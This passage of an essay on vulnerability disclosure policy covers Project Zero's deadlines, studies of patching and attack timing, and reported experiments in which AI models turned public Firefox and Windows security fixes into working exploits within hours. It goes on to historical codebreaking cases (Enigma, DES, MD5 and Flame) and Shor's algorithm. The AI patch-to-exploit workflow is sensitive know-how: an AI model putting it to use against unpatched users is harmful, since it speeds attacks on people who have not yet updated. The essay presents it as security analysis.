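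The disagreement between CERT/CC and Project Zero about early access matters more for this question. CERT/CC may warn operators of critical infrastructure before the public if it thinks they are at risk. Project Zero usually refuses requests for early access, because it has seen early sharing lead to leaks, slower patches and inconsistent decisions about whom to include. Anyone who wants to give chosen defenders a head start has to deal with the same problems.

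Project Zero seldom has to publish a flaw before a fix is available. Of 1,927 flaws it reported between February 2015 and July 2025, makers fixed 1,629 (85 per cent) within 90 days and another 238 (12 per cent) in the 14-day grace period. It published the remaining 60 without a fix available. Google has extended the deadline in ten cases, and allowed 216 days for Spectre and Meltdown, two flaws in computer processors.

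Project Zero argues that even those 60 publications did little harm, because it usually publishes one part of what an attack needs, and anyone skilled enough to supply the rest could have found another flaw. If so, hardly anyone is in what Shevlane and Dafoe call the Goldilocks zone, able to use the report but unable to manage without it. The argument was reasonable when supplying the rest took an expert, but AI models have weakened it, as the experiments below show.

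### Announcing that a flaw exists

Since July 2025, Google Project Zero has announced flaws about a week after reporting them to the product's maker. Each announcement gives the maker's name, the product, the date of the report and the deadline, but the technical details still stay private until the deadline. For example, Project Zero's public list for November 2026 shows that it reported a flaw in Apple's image-handling software on 30 October, with a deadline of 28 January 2027.

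Willis (2025), who announced the change for Project Zero, wanted to shorten what he calls the upstream patch gap. For instance, a chip company may fix its driver while phone makers that use the driver take months to include the fix in their own updates. An early notice prompts phone makers to ask the chip company what is coming. It also lets outsiders measure the time between the first report of a flaw and the fix reaching users' phones.

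Willis argues that the notices don't help attackers, because everyone already assumes that complicated software has flaws. The notices are an idea hazard in Bostrom's sense, but a mild one, since no attacker would be surprised to learn that Apple's image software has another flaw. Attackers do learn from a notice where a skilled team has just found a flaw, and that may be more useful now that an AI model can search a product cheaply. Project Zero called the policy a trial and promised to monitor its effects. The policy changes little for ordinary users, who can't do much with a warning that contains no fix or details.

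### Do makers patch faster under pressure?

The best-known test is *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (2010), by Arora, Krishnan, Telang and colleagues. They combined records from CERT/CC and the website SecurityFocus to estimate how publicly disclosing a flaw affected a software maker's chance of releasing a patch. Disclosure made a patch nearly two and a half times as likely at any given moment. For a maker with a constant 1 per cent chance of releasing a patch each day, that would cut the average wait from 100 days to about 40. Makers also patched severe flaws sooner, and open-source projects were quicker than companies that kept their code private.

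However, a flaw that attackers are already using is more likely to become public and also more likely to get a quick patch, so the attacks may account for part of the effect.

Project Zero's experience is consistent with the estimate. One software maker's response times improved by 40 per cent over seven years, and another began issuing security updates twice as often in response to the policy. But there was no comparison group, and software companies may have been improving anyway.

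A study by the security company Kenna and the Cyentia Institute seems to suggest the opposite. It looked at 473 flaws that attackers had exploited, and according to a press release carried by TMCnet (2020), publishing an exploit before a patch was available did not make companies fix the flaw more urgently. This is a fair reason not to publish attack code, but it is weaker evidence against deadlines, which give the maker time to act before anything is published. The sample also leaves out every flaw that attackers never exploited, including any that a maker patched quickly because of a publication.

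On balance, pressure probably does produce faster patches. Whether it also produces more attacks is a separate question.

### Does immediate disclosure bring more attacks?

In *Are Markets for Vulnerabilities Effective?*, Ransbotham, Mitra and Ramsey (2012) used two years of security alerts to study programmes that pay people for reporting flaws responsibly instead of publishing them at once. Flaws that went through these programmes had a lower risk of exploitation, and attacks on them spread less and were attempted less often. Critics had feared that information leaking from the programmes would cancel their benefit.

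The result on risk may not be robust. Ransbotham, Mitra and Ramsey's 2008 conference version also used two years of alerts, but it found that exploitation was no less likely under the programmes, although attacks came later. Both versions found a lower volume of attacks.

In a larger study, *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks*, Mitra and Ransbotham (2015) compared full disclosure with limited disclosure, in which the finder tells the maker or security companies before the public. They found that full disclosure made attacks begin sooner, spread faster and reach more of the target firms, but the total number of attacks was about the same. Their data were 2.4 billion alerts from intrusion detection systems at 960 firms, as they explain in LSE Business Review.

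The total was the same because attacks on fully disclosed flaws also ended sooner. Mitra and Ransbotham infer that attackers gave up because firms had put protection in place earlier. They therefore do not conclude that limited disclosure is better. Their explanation is plausible, but they infer it from when the attacks stopped, and attackers might have moved on to a newer flaw for other reasons.

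The total number of attacks may also be the wrong measure of harm. If an attacker does most of the damage the first time they get into a company, one attack on each of a hundred companies is worse than ten attacks on each of ten. Full disclosure did spread attacks across more companies. Alerts can't show how many attacks succeeded. Detection systems are also poor at recognising attacks on flaws that nobody has described yet, so alert counts understate the harm of keeping flaws secret.

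Full disclosure seems to bring both *k* and *a* forward. Defenders hear sooner and probably act sooner, as the claim predicts, but attackers also start sooner, and there's no sign that total attacks fall. Mitra and Ransbotham also found that full disclosure had a stronger effect when people reported more flaws, perhaps because security staff were too busy to keep up. That is a bad sign for 2026, given the surge in disclosures.

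### A patch is also a disclosure

Coordinated disclosure was supposed to avoid this trade-off by releasing the fix before the details, but anyone can learn the details by comparing the fixed version with the old one. Security researchers call a flaw that is public but not yet patched everywhere an N-day, where N is the number of days since the flaw became public.

With open-source software, the attacker may not have to wait for the update, because developers put the fix into the public code before they ship the finished product. KIberblick's *Offenes Modell macht Patches zu Exploits* (2026) explains that Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, describes its security fixes as ordinary improvements until the release. Project Zero considers a public code change roughly equal to disclosure, even if it is not labelled as a security fix. It publishes details 30 days after a fix because attackers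 work them out anyway, while few defenders have the resources for the same analysis.

The patch gap, the time between a fix becoming visible to outsiders and its reaching users, mattered less when an expert needed several weeks to read a patch. *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026), a study from the AI company Anthropic, cites a 2020 analysis by the security firm Mandiant in which attackers took a month or more to exploit 16 of 25 already patched flaws. The WannaCry attack came 59 days after the patch for the flaw it used. An organisation that installed updates within a month was fairly safe from this kind of attack.

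### What AI models can do with a patch

Xiao and colleagues tested how much AI models shorten that time. They gave six of Anthropic's models 18 security fixes from Firefox's JavaScript engine, the part of the browser that runs programs on web pages. The models had to trigger the flaw behind each fix, then use it to run their own code.

The strongest model, Claude Mythos Preview, triggered 14 of the 18 flaws and built working exploits for eight. The first exploit took just under an hour, and all eight took roughly 12 hours. Opus 4.8, which Anthropic had released to the public, built two. Two other models built one each, and the rest built none. The 18 fixes were visible in public code for a median of 19 days before the release that included them. The model could have built its first exploit 18 days before users could get the update.

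Keeping source code secret did not prevent this. In the second part of the study, the models worked on 21 Windows flaws without Microsoft's source code. Mythos Preview triggered 18 and used eight to take full control of the machine, for about $2,000 each. No other model managed a complete attack. Mythos Preview triggered 13 of the 14 flaws that Microsoft had rated as less likely or unlikely to be exploited.

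These tests were easier than real attacks in some ways. For Firefox, the models attacked the engine alone, without the rest of the browser's protections, and they received fixes already marked as security fixes. The Windows flaws help only an attacker who can already run programs on the machine. A real campaign also has to find targets and avoid detection. The public models ran with their safeguards against misuse turned off.

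Four months later, an experiment by the research group Epoch AI removed most of these limits. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) and their colleagues used GLM 5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. They gave the model the current version of Firefox, some simple tools and whatever was public on the day of each release. It had to work out which code changes were security fixes.

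GLM 5.3 successfully attacked all six versions of Firefox released between 17 September and 26 October 2026, each time producing a web page that could read a file from a visitor's computer without the visitor clicking on anything. Computing cost about $1,000 per version. The team allowed 48 hours per attempt, and the fastest took 12 hours. No provider's safeguards stopped the model.

The $1,000 leaves out a lot of preparation. Ament and colleagues spent more than $100,000 in total on the Firefox work, including the test environment and early trials. A criminal starting from nothing would have to pay for some of that, although only once. The team also spent around $100,000 on similar attacks against Google's Chrome browser, which failed. They don't regard the failure as strong evidence that Chrome is safe, since better instructions or a stronger open-weight model might succeed.

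The attacks on the newest versions of Firefox also needed a second, unpublished flaw. KIberblick reports that the model rediscovered this flaw by itself in every attempt. The team told Mozilla, which fixed it in the release of 27 October. Hiding fixes would have removed only part of the danger, because the attacks used both the published fix and an unpublished flaw that was very easy to rediscover.

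AI models also affect Project Zero's case for publishing unfixed flaws. An expert is no longer needed to supply the missing parts of an attack, because a model can do it, so more people can use a published report. But if the same model finds new flaws on its own, those people also need the report less. Nobody has measured which effect is larger.

### How fast attackers and users move now

In 2025, attackers began exploiting a flaw an average of seven days before its patch was released, according to Google Cloud's *M-Trends 2026*. Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* reports that the average was 63 days after the patch in 2018 and one day before it in 2024.

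A negative average can only come from zero-days, so it mixes the problem of secret flaws with the problem of slow updates and does not show that attackers now read patches instantly. It also leaves out flaws that nobody exploits, which are the great majority. Individual cases better show how quickly attackers react to a publication. Digital Today reports that attackers exploited a flaw in Langflow, a tool for building AI applications, 20 hours after its disclosure, and one in the program Marimo after 9 hours and 41 minutes. KIberblick reports that in August 2026 someone scanned a security fix by a developer working in the programming language OCaml ten minutes after it appeared.

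Users are much slower. According to CyberScoop, Verizon's 2026 study of data breaches, which covered more than 13,000 organisations, found that the median time to patch a flaw fully was 43 days, up from 32 the year before. Organisations had fully fixed only 26 per cent of the flaws that the US government lists as known to be under attack, down from 38 per cent. The data end in October 2025, according to CPO Magazine, so the AI models of 2026 can't have caused the decline. The more likely cause is that organisations had about 50 per cent more critical flaws to patch.

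Software that updates itself does better, but not well enough:

| Software | From visible fix to working exploit | From visible fix to users |
|---|---|---|
| Firefox, early 2026 (Xiao and colleagues) | Under 1 hour for the fastest | 19 days to release (median) |
| Firefox, autumn 2026 (Ament and colleagues) | 12 to 48 hours | Weekly releases |
| Windows, with Microsoft's automatic patching service (Xiao and colleagues) | Hours | 7 days to reach 90 per cent of devices, forced restart on day 11 |

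If a Firefox fix becomes visible on a Monday and ships the following Monday, an attacker who needs two days to build a working exploit has one by Wednesday. Every user is then exposed for at least five days, even those who update as soon as the fix ships. At an organisation that takes 43 days to update, the attacker has about six weeks.

### What is left of the case for deadlines

A disclosure deadline helps most when the fix reaches users faster than attackers can read it. Fixes for browsers, operating systems and most business software no longer arrive in time if the attacker has a good AI model, though Chrome may be an exception, judging by one failed attempt. Fixes still arrive in time for online services whose operators can update their own servers before outsiders see any change.

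Deadlines still put pressure on software makers, who seem able to keep up. Mosk found that companies with early access to Mythos Preview fixed reported flaws as quickly as before, despite the extra disclosures. But Mosk could not observe whether users installed the patches, and the companies' early access began months before GLM 5.3 made similar work cheap for anyone.

Going back to silence would be worse, because an unfixed flaw leaves every user exposed to whoever finds it next, and AI makes it more likely that someone will. RAND put the chance that somebody else finds a flaw within 90 days below 1 per cent, but if the chance of that happening within a year were 50 per cent, a hypothetical figure, the 90-day chance would be about 16 per cent. That is a reason to shorten deadlines, at least for makers that can write a sound fix in less time. Project Zero's additional 30 days are also less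 useful than they were if attackers need only a day or two to get the details from the patch.

Most of the gain would have to come from the time after the fix is written. Ament and colleagues recommend keeping fixes private until they are ready to ship, moving them faster from test versions to the main release, and not publishing several fixes together if an attacker could combine the flaws. Firefox and Chrome have already moved to weekly updates. Microsoft can install some patches without a restart, which removes one common reason for delaying them. Keeping fixes private is awkward for open-source projects, because their developers normally review each other's changes in public. The Windows results also show that keeping the code secret stops working once the patch is out.

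Xiao and colleagues would rather reduce the number of flaws, by rewriting important components in programming languages that prevent common memory errors and by adding protections that block whole classes of attack. That will take years. Until then, the most exposed users are those with routers, medical devices and industrial control systems, which may update only during fixed maintenance periods or when the manufacturer allows it. Their owners can't patch a flaw in the hours before attackers exploit it, so they will have to rely on other protection, such as keeping the devices off the open internet.

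## Signals intelligence: Enigma, radar jamming, DES and Flame

Outsiders seldom learn what the target of a secret exploit knew, or when, because attackers keep their files secret. Signals intelligence, the interception and decoding of other people's messages, has older cases in which many files from both sides are public. In one case the target kept using a broken cipher despite years of warnings, and in another the target was protected from a danger it didn't know about.

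### What Germany knew about Enigma

Enigma was the cipher machine that the German armed forces used for radio messages in the Second World War. Its rotors turned with each keystroke and scrambled the letters, and a plugboard swapped some letters in pairs. The rotor and plug settings formed the key. Polish mathematicians broke the military machine in the early 1930s and gave their methods to Britain and France in 1939. Britain and later the United States went on to read Enigma messages on a huge scale. The British government admitted this only in 1974, according to the history *Delusions of Intelligence*.

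Germany found out about the Polish success only after it had conquered Poland. Meyer's *Der Fall WICHER*, a history the NSA kept classified until 2007, describes how German codebreakers got proof in late 1939. They captured Polish cipher staff in occupied Czechoslovakia, along with decoded German messages. The prisoners said Poland had broken Enigma but couldn't explain how, because the young mathematicians who had done it had escaped. A German army officer then kept the captured papers from the high command's cipher experts, with whom he was on bad terms.

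The Germans studied the machine again and found a weakness. Operators enciphered the starting position of each message twice, which sometimes revealed the key. Exploiting this would have taken a special machine or a long punched-card operation. The Germans doubted that the Poles had managed anything so large, but the Poles had built such a machine. After Germany dropped the double encipherment and raised the number of swapped letter pairs from six to ten in 1940, its experts were less worried.

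Germany therefore knew that someone had broken Enigma, but not how. The changes of 1940 defeated the main Polish method but not the British one, in which codebreakers guessed part of a message's wording and used machines to search for settings that fitted the guess.

More warnings followed in August 1943. An agent in Washington reported that the Americans were reading orders to U-boats, the German submarines, and Allied forces turned up at one U-boat rendezvous after another. Ratcliff, in *Search for Security*, studied the German navy's surviving inquiries and found that the investigators used flawed methods and wouldn't seriously consider rather obvious signs. They blamed Allied agents and, above all, superior Allied radar and location equipment.

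The Allies encouraged this mistake. When decoded messages had located a submarine, they often sent an aircraft to "sight" it before they attacked, so that the Germans had another explanation for how it was found. They sometimes skipped this step. In March 1944 they sank a submarine and the tanker *Brake* at a meeting point in the Indian Ocean without such cover, and the German navy responded by giving each U-boat its own cipher settings.

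German secrecy made the warnings less useful. A 1940 order from Hitler restricted information to those who needed it, so the navy apparently never learned of the Polish affair, and the high command never saw the report from Washington. Meyer describes several improvements to Enigma, any one of which could have ended Allied codebreaking against it. One was a rotor with adjustable notches that a manufacturer had ready for production in February 1943. Officials put off a decision because they still considered Enigma secure. A factory was finishing 12,000 of the rotors when the war ended.

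Even changes the Germans made for the wrong reasons could work. In February 1942 the U-boats adopted a fourth rotor, which shut the Allies out of the boats' Atlantic messages for about ten months. Later in the war German commanders moved their most important messages from Enigma to landlines, couriers and an enciphered teleprinter that they trusted completely, although the Allies were reading it too.

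Meyer thinks that by 1944 many German officers acted as if they knew the Allies were reading Enigma, whereas Ratcliff argues that the navy never realised this. Both views can be true because most of the suspicious officers thought traitors were supplying the keys. Changing the keys more often and vetting clerks were sensible responses to that threat, and Germany did a lot of both. The navy did not learn until 1944, from a lieutenant named Frowein, that an attacker could find the key from 50 guessed letters without a traitor's help. It decorated him and ordered new rotors, but too late to matter.

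### Two navies reading each other's messages

While the Allies read Enigma, the German navy's codebreakers, the B-Dienst, were reading Naval Cypher No. 3, which the British, American and Canadian navies used to direct Atlantic convoys. The Naval Historical Society of Australia reports that the B-Dienst read it throughout 1942 and was decoding 80 per cent of the messages by December. The codebreakers sometimes knew of a convoy's change of route ten or twenty hours before the ships turned.

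The Allies found this out by reading Enigma. *Compromise of Naval Ciphers #3 and #5*, a history by the US Navy's codebreaking unit, OP-20-G, gives the dates. On the evening of 18 February 1943, German headquarters rearranged two lines of U-boats and formed a third within half an hour. The third line met convoy ON 166 on the morning of the 20th. On 26 February, OP-20-G warned the head of the US Navy that the Germans seemed to know the convoy's new route.

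Proof came in May, when the unit decoded three messages to U-boats about expected convoys. One placed convoy HX 237 less than two nautical miles from where its escort had reported it in Naval Cypher No. 3 for the same time. The Allies replaced the cipher on 10 June, 104 days after the first warning.

A second OP-20-G history, *Compromise of Allied Codes and Ciphers by German Naval Communication Intelligence*, explains the delay. The revealing German messages had a second layer of encipherment, which was hard to break. The unit also lacked the Allied convoy messages it needed for comparison, and it doubted that anyone had a complete file of them. The British had noticed leaks earlier and done nothing. The Independent's *Revealed* blames a careless mistake at Bletchley Park, Britain's codebreaking centre, but also quotes a woman who worked there and thought it unlikely that its chief had failed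 to warn the Admiralty.

The German navy had a similar clue that the Allies were reading its messages. In April 1943 the B-Dienst decoded an Allied report that placed five U-boats in an area where none had used the radio for several days. Admiral Dönitz, who commanded the navy, called this "disquieting", according to Weapons and Warfare. But radar or a patrolling aircraft could have explained how the Allies found the U-boats. The Allies had much better evidence that their own cipher was broken, because the Germans sent their U-boats positions copied almost exactly from Allied messages, which only a broken cipher could explain. So the B-Dienst lost its secret mainly because the people who used its intelligence were careless with it.

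The new cipher helped, but only temporarily. OP-20-G counted at least 39 suspected or confirmed leaks from January to June 1943. After the change, it counted only one confirmed leak in October and one in November. The Germans normally needed five to seven months to make good progress against a new codebook. Replacing ciphers and codebooks regularly therefore protects a target even when it can't tell whether anyone is reading its messages.

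The number of ships the change saved is harder to estimate. The U-boats were already losing by May 1943, just when German intelligence on convoys was at its best. In their last group attack that month, they had a decoded rendezvous point for convoy HX 239, but they lost at least six submarines and had to give up with the convoy still in sight. Aircraft had become so dangerous that knowing the convoy's position no longer helped.

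### Foil strips that both sides kept back

Aircraft can confuse radar by dropping thousands of strips of aluminium foil in bundles, each of which looks like another aircraft. Britain called the strips Window, and Germany called them Düppel. According to the RAF Museum's *Bundle of Window*, both countries had the idea early in the war but held it back for fear that the enemy would copy it. The first use would reveal the whole secret, because anyone could pick the foil up off the ground.

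Britain first used Window to jam German radar over Hamburg on the night of 24 July 1943. German radar stations reported impossible numbers of bombers, and the History Learning Site quotes one controller as saying "The enemy are reproducing themselves". Night fighters waited for directions but received none. Britain lost 12 of the 791 aircraft it sent, according to *Operation Gomorrah is launched*.

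| British night bombing, 1943 | Sorties | Aircraft lost | Loss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raids on the Ruhr, March to July, without Window | 18,506 | 872 | 4.7% |
| Hamburg, 24 July, first use of Window | 791 | 12 | 1.5% |
| All other night sorties in the ten days from 24 July | 3,516 | 118 | 3.4% |

At the Ruhr rate, Britain would have lost about 37 aircraft on the first night, so Window probably saved around 25. The comparison is rough, because the Ruhr had stronger defences and the last row includes minelaying and other minor flights. The later rise to 3.4 per cent is consistent with the German change in tactics, from using ground radar to guide each fighter to sending fighters to hunt the bombers by eye. Within months, the Germans also had a night-fighter radar on a different wavelength, which the existing foil didn't jam.

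The foil surprised the radar operators, but German experts had expected it for at least 18 months. According to a timeline in *Düppel considerations*, professors discussed it at a conference in January 1942, and an air ministry department called for immediate countermeasures that October. The usual explanation for the slow progress is that Göring, the head of the air force, severely restricted work on it because he feared the British would get the idea. This explanation is plausible, because engineers can't test radar against foil, or train operators to recognise it, without telling many people what it does. But an expert was lecturing on countermeasures in November 1942, so the restrictions can't have been complete. Germany was also short of engineers and factories.

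Each side was protecting an idea that the other already had, so in that respect the secrecy was pointless. Shevlane and Dafoe's question about counterfactual possession, whether the enemy would get the knowledge anyway, would have been the right one to ask, but neither government could answer it. Britain lost more aircraft over the Ruhr because of its caution. If Window had lowered the loss rate there to 3.4 per cent, about 240 more aircraft would have come back, though Germany would also have adapted sooner.

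Civilians in Hamburg suffered because Germany was unprepared. The first raid killed more than 1,500 of them, and the later raids killed far more.

### A cipher strengthened in secret

In the early 1970s a bank asked IBM for a way to protect messages between its cash machines and its computers. The US government adopted the resulting cipher in 1977 as the Data Encryption Standard (DES). It published the algorithm in full but not the reasons for its design, and many people suspected a hidden weakness the NSA could use.

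Coppersmith (1994), in *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks*, revealed that IBM's designers knew by 1974 of a powerful attack, now called differential cryptanalysis, and built DES to resist it. After talks with the NSA, IBM kept the design rules secret because they would have exposed the attack, which also worked against many other ciphers. According to an encyclopedia entry on SolarSPELL, which cites the journalist Steven Levy, the NSA asked for this secrecy.

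The attack works on pairs of messages. DES mixes text with pieces of the key by an operation called XOR, written ⊕, which gives 1 where two bits differ and 0 where they match. If *a* and *b* are two pieces of text and *k* is an unknown piece of the key, then

(*a* ⊕ *k*) ⊕ (*b* ⊕ *k*) = *a* ⊕ *b*

and the key cancels out. An attacker who chooses both messages knows how they differ at this point without knowing the key.

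Next, DES passes the mixed bits through lookup tables called S-boxes, each of which turns six bits into four. In one table, 32 pairs of inputs differ by the pattern 110100. Only eight of the 16 possible output differences occur for those pairs, and one occurs for eight pairs, whereas in a perfectly even table each would occur for two. An attacker who predicts the most common difference will therefore be right a quarter of the time. DES repeats this process for 16 rounds, and the attacker needs a series of such predictions to be right. If the final difference comes out as predicted, the earlier predictions were probably right too, and the attacker can work back to parts of the key.

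IBM chose the tables and the connections between them to make every such series unlikely. The best one left to an attacker needs luck in three tables at once in every second round, with a chance of 35/8192, or about 1 in 234. The most efficient version of the attack has to get through 12 rounds, so it needs that luck six times:

(35/8192)^6 ≈ 1 / (1.6 × 10^14)

The attacker therefore has to get the target's machine to encrypt about 160 trillion messages, which is more than a million gigabytes of text. Coppersmith reasonably calls the attack infeasible.

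Eli Biham and Adi Shamir, two researchers in Israel, worked out the method independently. In *Differential Cryptanalysis of DES-like Cryptosystems* (1990), they broke an eight-round version of DES in a few minutes on a personal computer. Their attack was faster than trying every key for any version with up to 15 rounds. Two years later, they improved the method enough to break the full 16 rounds, but that attack was impractical. In a later book, *Differential Cryptanalysis of the Data Encryption Standard*, they report that IBM admitted keeping the method secret for 18 years.

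This case counts against the claim, at least for the banks and companies that used DES. They had protection from the day the standard took effect, about 13 years before anyone published the attack. They didn't need to know about the attack because a few designers had prepared for it. Coppersmith helped design DES and admits to strong opinions about it, but Biham and Shamir's results support his account. They showed that the DES tables resisted the attack much better than random ones would have.

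Other designers had no such help. The Japanese telephone company NTT proposed a cipher called FEAL in the 1980s, and cryptographers broke a four-round version in 1988 and an eight-round version in 1990 with early forms of the same attack. Biham and Shamir also used the attack against several other ciphers and hash functions. While it stayed secret, anyone who relied on these designs was exposed to every government that knew it. Nobody outside those governments knows whether any of them used it.

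Working in secret also meant that fewer people looked for other weaknesses. In the early 1990s Mitsuru Matsui, a Japanese cryptographer, found a related attack on DES, linear cryptanalysis, which needs less text and doesn't require the attacker to choose it. One of IBM's design rules gave partial protection. Coppersmith describes a stronger rule that would have protected DES better, but as far as he remembered, the team hadn't used it. Open discussion in the 1970s might have produced that rule, though it might equally have given the attack to people who would have used it on weaker ciphers.

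The DES designers protected every user of the cipher against an attack they didn't disclose. Such a fix keeps the attack secret only if nobody works backwards from it. Academics examined the published tables in 1976 and recovered several of the design rules, but not the attack. AI models can now turn a software patch into a working exploit within hours, so a silent fix today would be much less likely to keep an attack secret for more than a decade.

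### Public-key cryptography at GCHQ

Governments have also kept purely defensive inventions secret, including public-key cryptography. Two people using an ordinary cipher have to agree on a secret key before they can communicate safely. In public-key cryptography, each person publishes a key that anyone can use to lock a message and keeps private the key that unlocks it.

At GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, James Ellis suggested around 1970 that people could exchange encrypted messages without first sharing a secret key. Clifford Cocks found a practical method in 1973, and Malcolm Williamson found another in 1974. Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published the idea in the United States in 1976, and three other academics published a method like Cocks's in 1977. GCHQ didn't disclose its work until 1997, according to the US Department of Defense's profile *Whitfield Diffie*.

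By 1997 public-key cryptography was protecting internet traffic around the world, so the secrecy had kept it from the public for only the three or four years academics took to find the same thing. The harm would have been far greater if they had taken until 1997. GCHQ presumably kept quiet partly because better ciphers for everyone would make its own eavesdropping harder.

GCHQ also seems to have missed much of the value of its own invention. Schneier points out in *The Secret Story of Nonsecret Encryption* that the British didn't see it as a way to manage keys and never thought of digital signatures, which prove who sent a message. Late in 1977, Ellis wrote that many colleagues feared impostors might make the method unusable, though Diffie and Hellman had already proposed digital signatures in print. Academics working on commercial problems thought of uses that hadn't occurred to GCHQ's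 researchers, who were working on military security.

### MD5 and Flame

In May 2012 security researchers found Flame, a spying program that had infected computers in the Middle East. Press reports attributed it to the United States and Israel. It spread partly by posing as a Windows update with a valid Microsoft signature. This worked because part of Microsoft's systems still relied on a method that cryptographers had warned about for years.

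The method was MD5, a hash function, which turns any file into a short string of characters, or fingerprint. A digital signature normally covers only the fingerprint, so if an attacker can make a harmless file and a dangerous one with the same fingerprint, a signature on the first is also valid for the second. Chinese researchers published the first pairs of files with matching MD5 fingerprints in 2004, but the files in each pair were nearly identical, which limited their use. In a chosen-prefix attack, the attacker starts with two quite different files and adds calculated data to both until their fingerprints match.

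In 2008, Marc Stevens, of the Dutch research institute CWI, and six colleagues used a chosen-prefix attack on MD5 to forge a certificate that would have let them impersonate almost any secure website. Microsoft then told the companies that issue certificates to stop using MD5 by 15 January 2009, and Stevens released his attack software that June. But Microsoft itself kept issuing MD5 signatures for at least another year, Stevens told Communications of the ACM. The signatures came from a licensing service for its Terminal Server software, and Windows accepted the certificates it issued as proof that a program came from Microsoft.

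So Microsoft had at least a year's notice, or more than five years counting from 2004. The public warning was detailed and included a demonstration. In response, certificate companies stopped using MD5, and Microsoft put a lot of effort into moving its own products to safer functions but overlooked one service. Ronald Cramer, who led CWI's cryptology group, called this an "important oversight" in an interview with TechWeekEurope. In the exposure window, *r* has to include the time it takes an organisation to find every place where it uses the broken method. Companies now replacing their encryption because of quantum computers have the same problem on a much larger scale.

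The evidence suggests that Stevens's published software did not arm the attackers. Stevens found that Flame used an unpublished variant, and he told eWeek that its makers may well have been developing it before June 2009. In *Reverse-engineering of the cryptanalytic attack used in the Flame super-malware*, Fillinger and Stevens later reconstructed more of the method from the forged signature.

Systems that had stopped accepting MD5 after the public warning were safe from Flame's secret variant of the attack, because rejecting MD5 blocks every attack on it, published or not. Publicizing a general weakness can therefore protect people from secret techniques that exploit it. Once researchers had exposed Flame, Microsoft blocked the certificates involved within days.

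### When states hide a capability

In *Invisible Doomsday Machines*, the political scientists Brendan Green and Austin Long (2017) try to explain which secret capabilities governments reveal. Most weapons still work when the enemy knows about them, but some, such as a way of reading a cipher, may stop working altogether. However, a hidden weapon can't deter an enemy who doesn't know about it. Green and Long compare it to the device in the film *Dr. Strangelove* that would automatically destroy the world after an attack, which the Soviet Union had kept secret.

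In *Conceal or Reveal*, Green and Long (2019) predict that in a long peacetime rivalry a state will be more willing to reveal a capability if it could easily replace it and if the adversary would struggle to counter it. Their main evidence is the American hunt for Soviet missile submarines during the Cold War. In the 1960s the United States could track these submarines very well and kept this secret. After a spy ring told the Soviet Union, the Soviets took countermeasures, and the United States needed years to recover some of the tracking ability it had lost.

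By contrast, the Reagan administration revealed a capability in 1983, when it released intercepted Soviet radio conversations to prove that Moscow was lying about how it had shot down a Korean airliner. The intercepts were useful but not unique, and the Soviet air defence forces could not have changed their radios quickly or cheaply.

The table applies the two tests to this section's offensive capabilities. The judgements in the middle columns are rough, and the holders couldn't have been sure of them at the time.

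| Capability | Could the target counter it easily? | Could the holder replace it? | Prediction | What the holder did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading Enigma | Yes, with modified rotors | No | Hide | Hid it until 1974 |
| Reading Naval Cypher No. 3 | Yes, with a new codebook | Only after months | Hide | Hid it, but carelessly |
| Foil against radar | Partly, within weeks or months | Partly, with other jamming | Unclear | Hid it, then used it |
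| Differential cryptanalysis | Yes, in new ciphers | No | Hide | Hid it until others published it |
| Flame's attack on MD5 | Yes, by dropping MD5 | Yes, with the published attack | Unclear | Hid it |

The predictions hold up fairly well, but these are easy tests. Four of the five capabilities were ways of reading or forging messages, which spies gain little by advertising. Three of the five also come from wartime or a spying operation, not the peacetime rivalry that Green and Long had in mind. Radar-jamming foil fits the predictions least well, because Britain and Germany each feared that the other would copy it at least as much as they feared a countermeasure. *Correspondence* (2020), an exchange between David Allison and Stephen Herzog and Green and Long, discusses the risk that technology will spread.

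Green and Long's argument complicates comparisons between secret and open capabilities. If states hide mainly what a target could easily counter, then a warning would have helped most in the secret cases and could have helped little in many of the open ones. Defenders would look worse prepared in the secret cases partly because of secrecy and partly because of how governments choose what to hide. Governments would also have the strongest motive to withhold the most useful warnings.

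A compromise is to announce what a capability can do and keep the technical details secret. Holmes (2020), in *Article Review 145*, recommends this to governments that want to impress rivals without losing a military advantage. He also warns that a weapon kept completely secret may fail when needed, because its users can never practise with it under realistic conditions.

Such an announcement may not help the target much. Green and Long expect an adversary to disbelieve a claim that comes without proof. German codebreakers in 1939 had proof, their own decoded messages, but still couldn't tell from it which part of Enigma to fix. An announcement can also be deliberately misleading. In the 1980s the United States let the Soviet Union see that it had aircraft that were hard to detect by radar, but apparently fed it false information about how they worked. The CIA concluded in 1988 that knowing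 about the aircraft had helped the Soviets anticipate the threat and possibly focus their research, but it had no evidence that they had built a system to counter it.

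## Replacing encryption: the quantum threat and the AI discoveries of 2026

The quantum threat to encryption has been public since 1994, when the American mathematician Peter Shor published a method that would let a large enough quantum computer break the public-key cryptography that now protects nearly all internet traffic. Nobody has yet built such a computer, so defenders have had more than thirty years' notice. If open warnings give people time to prepare, encryption should be one of the best-prepared fields.

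### What Shor's algorithm would break

RSA, the public-key method that three academics published in 1977, relies on the difficulty of factoring. Multiplying two large prime numbers is easy, but an ordinary computer would take far too long to recover them from the product.

To factor a number *N*, choose a smaller number *b* and divide its powers *b*, *b*², *b*³ and so on by *N*. The remainders repeat after some number of steps *q*. If *q* is even, then *N* divides

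*b*^*q* − 1 = (*b*^(*q*/2) − 1)(*b*^(*q*/2) + 1)

and each bracket usually shares a factor with *N*. For *N* = 15 and *b* = 7, the remainders are 7, 4, 13 and 1, and then they repeat, so *q* = 4. The brackets are 48 and 50, which share the factors 3 and 5 with 15. If this fails, another *b* will probably work. The hard part is finding *q* when *N* has hundreds of digits, and Shor showed that a quantum computer could find it quickly. A similar method breaks elliptic-curve cryptography, which does the same job as RSA with shorter keys. Ciphers for people who already share a key are much less exposed.

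Attackers can record encrypted data now and decrypt it once they have a quantum computer. When a browser connects to a bank, the two use public-key cryptography to agree on a temporary key, then encrypt everything else with that key. Someone who records the whole connection can break the first step years later, recover the key and read the rest. Upgrading the bank's software in 2030 would not protect a connection recorded in 2026. *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat* (Paoletto, 2026) gives medical histories and financial records as examples of data at risk.

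This changes the exposure window. If data has to stay secret for *s* years, anything sent during the *s* years before attackers get their machine is already at risk. The window becomes

max(0, *r* − *L* + *s*).

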